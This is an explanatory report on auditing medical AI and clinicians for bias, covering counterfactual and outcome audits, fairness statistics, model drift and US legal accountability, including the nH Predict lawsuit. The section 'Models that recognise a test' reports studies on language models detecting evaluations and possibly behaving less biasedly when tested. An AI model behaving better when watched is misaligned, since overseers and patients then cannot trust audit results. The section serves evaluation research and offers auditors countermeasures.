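Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases, and its answers on the hospital records stayed the same about 95% of the time when they added demographic details. A model could score this well by ignoring everything after the main description, so they also tested it with added medical facts that should change the answer. The retrained model raised its urgency rating in every case where they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, and in 90% of cases where they added severe pain. They reported this check only for the two versions of Qwen, so MedLLaMA2's 97% could mean either that it is fair or that it largely ignores added text.

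### Why the audits disagree

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues found large effects of income and sexual orientation, which Young and Matthews did not test. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in patients' priority but race, language and insurance did not. Models may have become less prone to racial bias than to bias over other things that people hold against patients. Even on race, both Omar's results and the few differences that Young and Matthews found pointed towards more treatment for Black patients.

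The age of the models also matters. *Q-Pain* found different treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of mostly early studies, found that bias was pervasive. For example, GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of about 57% for White patients and up to 62% for Black patients. Cameron Young's team later gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real pain cases and found no effect of race or sex. Newer models have had more training in how to respond to people, which may have removed the most obvious prejudice. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Young and Matthews found in another 2026 audit that changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions by five commercial models.

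The result also depends on the task. Triage involves many borderline choices between neighbouring levels of urgency, so a small influence can change the answer. Pain ratings are harder to shift, especially if the case supplies the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their responses. An auditor using those cases would have found no bias because the models were barely judging the pain. Young and Matthews then removed the scores and described how the patients behaved instead.

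In an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, whether a model rated people one at a time or ranked them against each other affected the results about as much as the people's names did. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Names, labels and dialect

An auditor also has to choose how to tell the model who the patient is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: a stated race, a first name, earlier conversations with the chatbot, and African American dialect. Three models answered 14.8 million questions about symptoms, salaries and legal rights, such as whether someone with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor.

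The direction of the bias often depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one signal put Black users ahead and another put White users ahead, by more than the margins of error. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time.

One reason is that models often don't infer race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it guessed Black for 99% of the users whose race was stated as Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. An audit that uses names may find no bias because the model didn't infer the patient's race. Such a result is reassuring for patients whose notes contain only a name, but not for those whose notes state their race.

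OLMo 2, one of the three models, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two. The model seems to have responded to the grammar and vocabulary without guessing the user's race. Either way, a patient who writes in that dialect gets different advice than a patient with the same symptoms who writes in standard English.

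Researchers disagree about whether stating a patient's race makes bias easier or harder to find. Young and Matthews suspected that a label might make a model respond more cautiously and hide a bias that names would reveal. Their results did not support this, since the small shift in favour of Black patients was weaker with names and no bias against them appeared. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that very explicit signals produced stronger bias than subtle ones, though it warns that explicit signals may be unnatural. Few doctors' notes begin by stating that the patient is homeless and a lesbian, so an audit that uses such notes may exaggerate the bias that would appear in a clinic.

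Using only one name for each group can also mislead. In the first part of the pain study, Gemma 3 gave every other group slightly higher pain ratings than White men. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names. Patients with other identities scored 0.13 points higher than "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 points higher than "Todd Walsh". These differences are tiny, and the researchers did not test them formally. Still, if Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the result could have looked like a bias against White men, with no way to tell whether his race or his name had caused it.

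An auditor can also be misled by measuring the noise floor differently from the flip rate. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices, and using the same seed for both versions of a case removes some of the noise. One model in the pain study, Ministral 3, gave a different answer about strong opioids in 17% of plain reruns. When the researchers changed the patient's identity but kept the seed, its answer changed only 8% of the time, which makes the model look more consistent across different patients than across reruns of the same case. When the seeds differed, as in the reruns, the answer changed 19% of the time. Only this figure is comparable with the 17% noise floor, and it is barely higher.

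### When a different answer is justified

A counterfactual audit can show that a patient's identity changed the answer, but not whether the change was medically justified. A doctor should consider a pregnancy outside the womb when a young woman has sudden pain low in the abdomen, but not when a young man does. A model that gave both patients the same list of possible diagnoses would be worse than one that made this distinction, but an audit that counted every change as bias would penalise the better model.

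The answer depends on the decision as well as the trait. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so race might reasonably affect how strongly a doctor suspects it. But one case in the pain study involved a patient already known to have the disease. Once the diagnosis is certain, race is irrelevant to how much painkiller the patient needs.

Aljohani and colleagues made a similar distinction for triage. They treated changes due to race, language, insurance or housing as possible bias, but not necessarily those due to an ambulance crew's warning, a recent hospital stay or concerns about a child's safety at home. Qwen2.5-7B rated many children as more urgent when an ambulance crew had called ahead, which makes sense because crews usually do so when a patient looks seriously ill. The retrained version rated 10.5% of the children as less urgent when the only added detail was that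 they had arrived during a busy night or weekend. This is harder to justify, because a crowded waiting room doesn't make a child less ill.

Income is a harder case because a doctor might reasonably ask whether a patient can afford a scan and look for a cheaper way to get the same information. But a patient's income doesn't change whether she needs the scan, and if the model leaves the scan out of its recommendations, neither she nor her doctor will know there was a choice to make. Population statistics also don't settle whether a model should treat patients differently. If depression is more common in a group, that could be a reason to offer everyone in it a brief screening question, but hardly a reason to send a patient with a broken wrist for a full assessment.

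Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance which differences would be medically defensible for each trait and decision, so that auditors can't invent justifications after seeing the results. They also want clinicians to define a range of acceptable answers for each case. For example, two painkillers might both be reasonable for a broken leg. A model that usually gave men the stronger one and women the weaker one would be treating women differently for no medical reason, even though it made no medical error. The researchers' software can measure this kind of bias, but it needs ranges that clinicians have agreed on. So far, one geriatrician has reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty.

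## What tests of a model can miss

The clinic's referral software could pass both kinds of audit and still fail women. An auditor given access by the vendor might find that women and men with the same score have heart disease equally often, and that changing a patient's sex doesn't change her score. But the records may be wrong, the audit may have included too few women, or doctors may take the software's warnings less seriously when the patient is a woman.

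### Illness that never reached the records

An outcome audit relies on recorded diagnoses, which *Bias in medical AI* points out are often one clinician's subjective decision. If clinicians miss a disease more often in one group, the records undercount the disease in that group, and a model that misses the same patients looks accurate.

This happens with heart disease. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (Harris, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of emergency patients whose hearts were not getting enough blood. Hospitals mistakenly sent home about 2% of them. The odds of this mistake were 6.7 times as high for women under 55 and 2.2 times as high for patients who were not white. The figure for women is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 32.5. Hospitals were also more likely to send home patients who were short of breath or had a normal heart tracing, and both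 are true of the woman whose doctor decided to treat her anaemia first.

The table uses an invented example to show how such mistakes could mislead an auditor. Doctors have diagnosed heart disease in 90 of the 100 men who have it but only 60 of the 100 women with it. A model trained on those diagnoses flags nine in ten of the patients the doctors diagnosed and none of those they missed. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or model detects.

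| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have heart disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged by the model | 81 | 54 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 81% | 54% |

The audit would find no difference between men and women. If a better model also flagged 20 of the 40 women doctors had missed, the audit would count those 20 as false alarms.

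Wrong labels can also make a fair model look biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found many wrong labels in standard collections of chest X-rays, especially for the oldest patients. If those errors are random, a model will disagree with the labels more often for older patients, even if it reads their X-rays as accurately as those of younger patients.

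Over time, using a model can produce records that seem to confirm its predictions. *Predictably unequal* gives the example of software that directs cancer screening to groups with high cancer rates. Doctors diagnose more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities than in underserved ones, partly because they look harder for them there. The software would send more screening to affluent patients, which would lead to more diagnoses among them. Something similar could happen in intensive care. A model trained on records from hospitals that treated certain patients less aggressively might learn that such patients usually die. If doctors then withheld treatment from them, more would die, and the model's predictions would seem correct.

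The best remedy is to test people for the disease whether or not a doctor suspects it, as researchers did when they trained models on blood tests for diabetes. A clinic could offer heart scans to a random sample of patients with low scores, although this would be expensive, and hard to justify if the scans carried risks. It could also track heart attacks and deaths, which are harder to overlook than early disease but may take years to occur.

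Audits of doctors have the same problem, and it may be worse because a doctor often writes the records an auditor would use to judge him. If he dismisses women's symptoms and nobody else investigates them, his records will show few of the cases he missed.

### Patients whose group nobody recorded

An auditor can compare only the groups that appear in the records. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that information on race and ethnicity may be missing or wrong. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses an example data set of 20,413 patients on sudden kidney failure, in which 1,584 patients were recorded as Black, 508 as Asian, and 2,237 had no known ethnicity. If a quarter of the unknown patients were Asian, an audit that left them out would miss more than half of the Asian patients.

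The recorded categories can also be too broad. "Asian" may cover patients with family origins in Pakistan, Korea and the Philippines, so good results for one group could hide poor results for another. A hospital may note a disability only in free text, or a patient's language only when someone books an interpreter.

Some of these gaps exist for good reasons. Patients may not want a hospital to record their ethnicity or disability, and a detailed record can identify someone even without a name, such as when a hospital has treated only one deaf Vietnamese speaker with kidney failure. Privacy rules also limit who can check a published result. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.7 million operations on US military veterans. The researchers can share their code, but privacy and disclosure rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs prevent them from publishing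 the patient data.

Hospitals can fill some of the gaps in their records by asking patients how they describe themselves and explaining why it matters. To protect privacy, a hospital can run an outside auditor's code on its own computers and release only the totals. A counterfactual audit doesn't need recorded identities because the auditor writes the patient's identity into each case, but it won't find bias that comes from the records. Missing information hampers audits of doctors' decisions just as much, since they use the same records.

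### Groups too small to test

Even complete records may include too few patients to reveal a bias. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number an auditor needs. Suppose a model detects 90% of the men who have a disease but only 85% of the women. For two groups of equal size, the number of people with the disease needed in each is

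n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)²

= 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025

≈ 680.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The second bracket reflects how much the results in each group vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the auditor wants to detect.

If 2% of people have the disease, finding 680 affected women means testing about 34,000 women (680 ÷ 0.02), and the same number of men. To include 34,000 people from an ethnic group that makes up 5% of its patients, a hospital would need records on about 680,000 patients. Adding more people from the larger group helps, but even with unlimited data on everyone else, the auditor would need about 400 affected people from the smaller group. About 60 affected people in each group would be enough to detect a large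 difference, such as a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 70% in the other.

Many studies test models on very few patients from some groups. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* tested a method for making a model work equally well at all ages, but each test set had only 9 to 13 people over 50 with diabetes. Detecting one more of them would raise the model's sensitivity in that group by about 8 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers divided their data in five different ways, the method narrowed the gap between age groups three times, widened it once and made no difference once.

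A small study can also make a biased model look fair, because researchers often treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of equality. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, propose a stricter test. The auditor decides in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then calculates the range of differences consistent with the data. The model passes only if the whole range is within the limit. A study with too few patients produces a wide range, so the model does not pass.

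The result depends on the limit the auditor sets. Watson and colleagues borrowed a rule of thumb from US employment law for their calculations, allowing one group's sensitivity to be as low as 80% of the other's. They point out that a model could then detect 95 of every 100 cancers in one group and only 76 in the other, which doctors would probably find unacceptable. They suggest that a limit of about 95% might be more suitable, but a tighter limit requires more patients.

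Whether a model passes a fairness test can also depend on whether the auditor compares the cases it detects or the cases it misses. If a model detects 90% of cases in one group and 75% in the other, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 80% minimum. But the same model misses 10% of cases in the first group and 25% in the second, a ratio of 2.5. In one example, showing that a model was fair took about 1,200 patients if the auditor compared the share of cases detected, but 11,000 if the auditor compared the share missed. A vendor could therefore pass more easily if it were allowed to choose the measure after seeing the data.

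Hospitals can pool their records, and researchers can recruit more people from small groups. Neither would help much in testing a single doctor, who sees too few patients.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Auditors with perfect records on millions of patients could still disagree about whether a model was fair. A similar disagreement arose over COMPAS, a program that predicts who will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct, and that the first followed from the second because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with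 39% of the White defendants.

The same arithmetic applies to any model that divides patients into those it flags and those it doesn't:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the disease whom the model misses.
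- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags.

The formula follows from counting patients. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two false flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the share of the group that is falsely flagged by the share that is healthy, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate.

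The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 60% of flagged patients have the disease and the model misses 30% of cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Missed | 30 | 60 |
| Healthy but flagged | 47 | 93 |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% (47 of 900) | 11.7% (93 of 800) |

A healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely as one in group A to be sent for unnecessary tests. Lowering group B's false-positive rate to 5.2% would change either how reliable its warnings are or how many cases the model misses. If the model still missed 30% of cases, 77% of its warnings in group B would be correct, so warnings would no longer be equally reliable in both groups. If warnings stayed equally reliable, the model would detect only 62 of the 200 cases in group B, missing 69%.

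A hospital could use a different cut-off for each group. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the cut-off for the group with less disease brought both groups' false-positive and false-negative rates to between 26% and 29%. But by Chouldechova's formula, about 54% of warnings would then be correct in that group, compared with about 73% in the other. The hospital would also have to treat two patients with the same score differently because of their group.

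Watson and colleagues found the same conflict in a model that predicts whether bowel cancer will return. The cancer returned in 13.1% of non-White patients and 9.5% of White patients. If the model were as good at identifying each outcome in one group as in the other, the cancer would return in 16.7% of the non-White patients it flagged and 12.2% of the White ones. Among patients classified as low-risk, the figures would be 3.5% and 2.5%.

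A difference in false-positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a model is biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the rate can fall without anyone being better off. If the clinic also scored thousands of healthy young women and the software flagged none of them, the false-positive rate for women would drop, but the women it already flagged by mistake would still have unnecessary appointments.

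Since a model generally can't satisfy every measure when prevalence differs, people have to decide which errors matter most, preferably before they see the results. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls this a policy choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further checks, while calibration matters most when a doctor reads a score and applies one cut-off. For heart disease referrals, missing a case could be fatal, while an unnecessary appointment mainly wastes time and causes worry. If the next step were surgery, false positives would matter more.

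A more accurate model would make fewer errors of every kind and so reduce the conflict. The difference in prevalence is also worth checking, because it may only reflect doctors' failure to diagnose one group. The formula applies equally to doctors, since it does not depend on how anyone decides which patients to flag.

### When doctors use the advice

Doctors may follow a model's advice more often for one group than for another, and an audit of the model's output alone would miss this. If a model detected 90% of heart disease cases in both sexes, but doctors acted on 80% of its correct warnings about men and only 60% of those about women, 72% of men with the disease would get a referral, compared with 54% of women.

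Making a model's predictions fairer may also do little for patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test a feverish child under two for a urinary infection. The test usually requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2018 version took into account whether the child was Black. The 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any previous infection, and its sensitivity differed less between Black children and others.

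To estimate the effect on the children, the researchers listed the possible sequences of tests, treatments and infections, gave each outcome a value, and weighted each value by the outcome's probability. The average value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between Black children and others shrank by about half, but the change was not statistically significant. However, the recommendation about a catheter changed for 77 of the 292 children. Among the 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for one and 7 lost it. Among the 180 other children, 8 gained it and 35 lost it.

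This is good evidence that equal sensitivity and equal outcomes are different goals, but weaker evidence that the new version made no difference to patients. The researchers valued each outcome by what an insurer or patient might pay, which is a poor measure of a child's discomfort. With fewer than 300 children, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference.

A trial can directly test how doctors use a model's advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, both following the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4.

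| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, so the advice helped but left the gap between them about the same. Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 26% chose to have the patient come back in a week.

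The trial was too small to rule out a modest change in the gap, and it used only one case. More importantly, it did not test biased advice. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared response, whichever patient was in the video. The result suggests that doctors take good advice about equally well for both patients, but it doesn't show whether they would notice if a model advised less urgent care for the Black woman. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the written summary it received stated that the heart tracing was abnormal, while the physicians had to spot this themselves.

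A better trial would use many cases, include some biased advice, and compare the final decisions for each group. Once a model is in use, a hospital can record how often doctors overrule it for women and for men. Doctors tested alone may also decide differently when they have colleagues and software to consult.

### Changes after the test

Goh and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers repeatedly until August 2023 and found that its advice stayed much the same. When they repeated the case on the versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A hospital that had relied on the trial would have been using software that sometimes gave different advice from the version tested.

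A model that stays the same can also become less fair as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked them until 2023. They compared the original models with versions that were recalibrated whenever predictions for patients as a whole became unreliable. The table shows how the difference in accuracy between women and men changed.

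| Model | Original version | Updated version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readmission | Grew | Returned to about its original size |
| Death | Grew | Grew more slowly |
| Pneumonia | Grew | Grew about as much |

The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell further for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but left the gap in place. The model's calibration was at first better for men than for women, but the gap narrowed as calibration for men got worse. Updates then helped men more than women, which kept the gap from closing. A gap between groups can therefore shrink because predictions for one group are getting worse.

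Only 9% of the operations were on women, so a check on all patients together mostly reflected how well the models worked for men. The study was exploratory and made many comparisons, so some of its significant results may be due to chance. Even so, the study is a strong reason to check each group separately after every update.

Sudden changes can be easier to notice. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts, and staff temporarily turned it off, according to Davis and colleagues. Moving a model to new patients can also cause problems. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* describes a model that predicts sudden kidney injury, trained on more than 700,000 veterans. Over 90% were men and their average age was 62, so the model may be less reliable for a young woman. The cut-off chosen locally also affects how many people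 in each group the model misses or wrongly flags.

A hospital can reduce these risks by testing a model on its own patients before using it, repeating the audit on a schedule, and keeping the old version until the new one has passed. Doctors' decisions also change as they gain experience and guidelines change, so an old test of a doctor's judgement may be no more reliable than an old audit of a model.

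### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an audit will understate its bias.

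Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether it did. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on a non-medical task in which adding a note that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual.

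Nobody appears to have shown that recognising a test makes a model treat groups of patients more equally. Two studies come close. In one of them, *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four older models to answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire than when they saw one question at a time. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. The models may have recognised the questionnaire and given more socially acceptable answers, but seeing all the questions together could have affected their answers in other ways. The study did not compare groups of patients.

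*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined bias more directly, noting that models may avoid openly prejudiced statements but still associate groups with stereotypes. In one task, ten models had to describe a Black patient and a white patient, then say which was more likely to follow medical advice and which to resist it. The researchers found stereotyped associations in all ten models, and these predicted the models' choices in such tasks. But the models had to choose one patient for each label, which could exaggerate a weak preference, and few doctors would ask such a question. The study suggests that audits can miss bias if they look only for open prejudice. It does not suggest that the models were hiding bias because they recognised a test.

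Auditors can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using real notes, with identifying details removed, in the same format that the hospital's software uses. They can also run the cases with and without telling the model that it is being tested, and check whether the difference between groups changes. The most direct check is to compare the audit with the model's advice to real patients.

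Doctors also know when someone is testing them. An earlier study using the same chest pain videos found bias in doctors' decisions, but the physicians in Goh's trial did better with the Black woman than with the White man. Goh and colleagues suggest that this may be because a researcher was watching the physicians on a video call, or because bias in doctors' decisions varies between studies.

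## Who answers for a biased decision

Suppose the woman whose doctor treated her anaemia first and the woman who scored 7 both have heart attacks six months later. Each learns that a specialist would probably have found her heart disease in time, and each suspects that a man with her symptoms would have got a referral. In the United States, both can go to their doctor, the hospital and the state licensing board, and then to court.

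| Step | If a doctor decided | If a score decided | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for reasons | The doctor explains, and his notes show what he knew | The doctor gives the score and the cut-off; the vendor usually owes the patient no explanation | A changed decision |
| Second opinion | Another doctor judges the decision from the same notes | Another doctor can judge the decision but not the formula | A changed decision |
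| Hospital review | The hospital questions the doctor and looks at his other cases | The hospital also questions whoever chose the software, and asks the vendor for test results | Limits on the doctor's work; a new cut-off, or no more software |
| Licensing board | The board demands an explanation and the records | The same, but the board has no power over the vendor | Reprimand, retraining, suspension or loss of licence |
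| Lawsuit | Lawyers question the doctor under oath | Lawyers can also seek documents from the hospital and vendor | Damages |

A hospital review can do more about software than about a doctor. If the hospital finds that its referral software underrates women, it can change the cut-off for every later patient the same day. It can also retrain a doctor who underrates women, but the retraining may not work. Patients may never hear what the review found, because most states keep hospitals' reviews of their own doctors confidential so that colleagues will speak frankly.

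The licensing board is more useful to the first woman than to the second. If the second woman's mother had died young of heart failure, for example, the board could discipline the woman's doctor for trusting the score anyway, but it can't discipline the people who built the formula, because they hold no medical licence. The FDA can act against the maker of a faulty medical device, but it doesn't regulate every risk score as a device and doesn't rule on individual patients' care.

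### Suing a doctor for bias

To win a malpractice suit, a patient has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a competent doctor would have provided, and that this harmed her. She can win without showing bias if any competent doctor would have referred her. Showing bias may not help her, though. If a competent doctor could reasonably have treated the anaemia first, she will probably lose, even if her own doctor would have referred a man straight away.

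Most malpractice claims fail, and most injured patients never make one. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena et al., 2011) found that 78% of claims against doctors covered by a large US insurer ended without payment to the patient. Localio and colleagues studied New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had sued.

There seems to be no national figure for how often patients win complaints or suits over discriminatory care, partly because nobody records which cases involve discrimination. The US government's register of malpractice payments sorts them under headings such as diagnosis, surgery and medication, with no main heading for discrimination. If a doctor dismissed a woman's chest pain because she was a woman, the case would appear under diagnosis, if at all.

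A patient can also sue for discrimination itself, since hospitals that take federal money may not discriminate by race, sex, age or disability. But the Supreme Court has made such suits difficult. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it held that individuals suing over race discrimination in federally funded programmes must prove the discrimination was intentional, so statistics showing an unequal effect aren't enough by themselves. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), it ruled out damages for emotional distress under several of these laws, including the one that covers healthcare. A patient who was humiliated but not physically injured may therefore have little to gain from suing.

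Intent is hard to prove from one case. The first woman can't point to the treatment of an otherwise identical man, and her doctor has a respectable medical reason, which he may sincerely believe explains what he did. His other patients' records might show a pattern, but a court may refuse access to protect their privacy, and one doctor rarely sees enough patients for a reliable comparison. So patients can sometimes hold a doctor accountable for a bad decision, but rarely for bias.

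The second woman could get much better evidence if a court ordered the vendor to cooperate. An expert could then run a counterfactual audit on her record and an outcome audit on other patients' records, provided somebody had kept the version of the software that scored her and the data it used. The audits would show only that the software treated women worse. She would still have to prove that somebody broke a legal duty by building, buying or following it.

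### Vendor, hospital and doctor

Suppose the software did underrate women because the vendor trained it on recorded diagnoses, which missed many women with heart disease. Suppose also that the hospital set the cut-off at 8 without checking how many women it would exclude, and that the doctor noticed that the patient's family history was worrying but followed the score anyway.

The doctor, the hospital and the vendor each have a defence. The doctor can say that hospital policy required him to use the cut-off, and that he had no way of knowing how the software worked. The hospital can say that it bought a widely used product and relied on the vendor's figures. The vendor can say that its software only gives advice, that the contract leaves the decision to the doctor, and that it didn't choose the cut-off. All three defences may be true, and a court may find that nobody acted unreasonably. Hatherley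 and colleagues mention a related worry, that black-box models could make clinicians less likely to accept responsibility for errors.

The doctor is the easiest to sue because courts already know how to judge doctors. Following the software's advice isn't a defence if a competent doctor would have ignored it. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and patients can sometimes sue it for choosing or monitoring equipment carelessly. The vendor is harder to sue because the patient has to show that the product was defective, and some US courts have doubted that software counts as a product. Vendors may also have contracts that make the hospital pay if a patient sues.

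When nobody clearly answers for a biased decision, the cause is a gap in the law more than the model's complexity. A hospital and a vendor could agree in writing who tests the software for each group of patients, who explains its results to a patient who asks, and who pays if it turns out to be biased, even if the software is a neural network that nobody can follow. Without such an agreement, a patient could be sent back and forth between the hospital and the vendor even when the software uses a published points formula.

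### The nH Predict lawsuit

Responsibility is simpler when one company makes and uses an algorithm, as in the best-known dispute over an insurer's algorithm. In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before an algorithm determined that he was done. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

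The algorithm, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If staff had to meet that target for every patient, they could depart from a 20-day projection by only about five hours. Human reviewers with so little freedom contribute little judgement to the decisions they put their names to.

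Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs filed a class action in November 2023. Their complaint is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. It alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, this would mean 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so those 18 successes are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. The low appeal rate does suggest that the appeals process was useless as a check on the algorithm.

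Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. Potter cites figures showing that these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, or some 380,000, and won more than 80% of those appeals.

A judge dismissed several of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The insurer's documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The lawsuit isn't about bias between groups of patients.

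The plaintiffs needed the company's records to answer the question. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) gave them many but not all of the documents they had asked for.

| UnitedHealth has to disclose | UnitedHealth can withhold |
| --- | --- |
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
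| The names of the people who designed, approved and introduced it | Documents about whether it met accepted medical standards, as a separate category |
| Its AI review board's records on nH Predict, and the board's members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| The savings it expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Pay, performance and discipline records for staff who recommend how long such care should last | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |

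The order also covers government investigations into the company's use of AI for these claims. It goes back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed. The court noted a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm.

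These documents could show who was responsible and what the company wanted from the algorithm, which outsiders can almost never find out. The plaintiffs still can't rerun the algorithm, because the court refused them its data and source code. It wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to a breach of contract claim. A patient who claimed that nH Predict gave Black patients fewer days of care than equally ill white patients would have a much stronger argument for seeing the data and code, though she would first need enough evidence to get the case into court.

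The case is also slow. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all the affected patients, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027.

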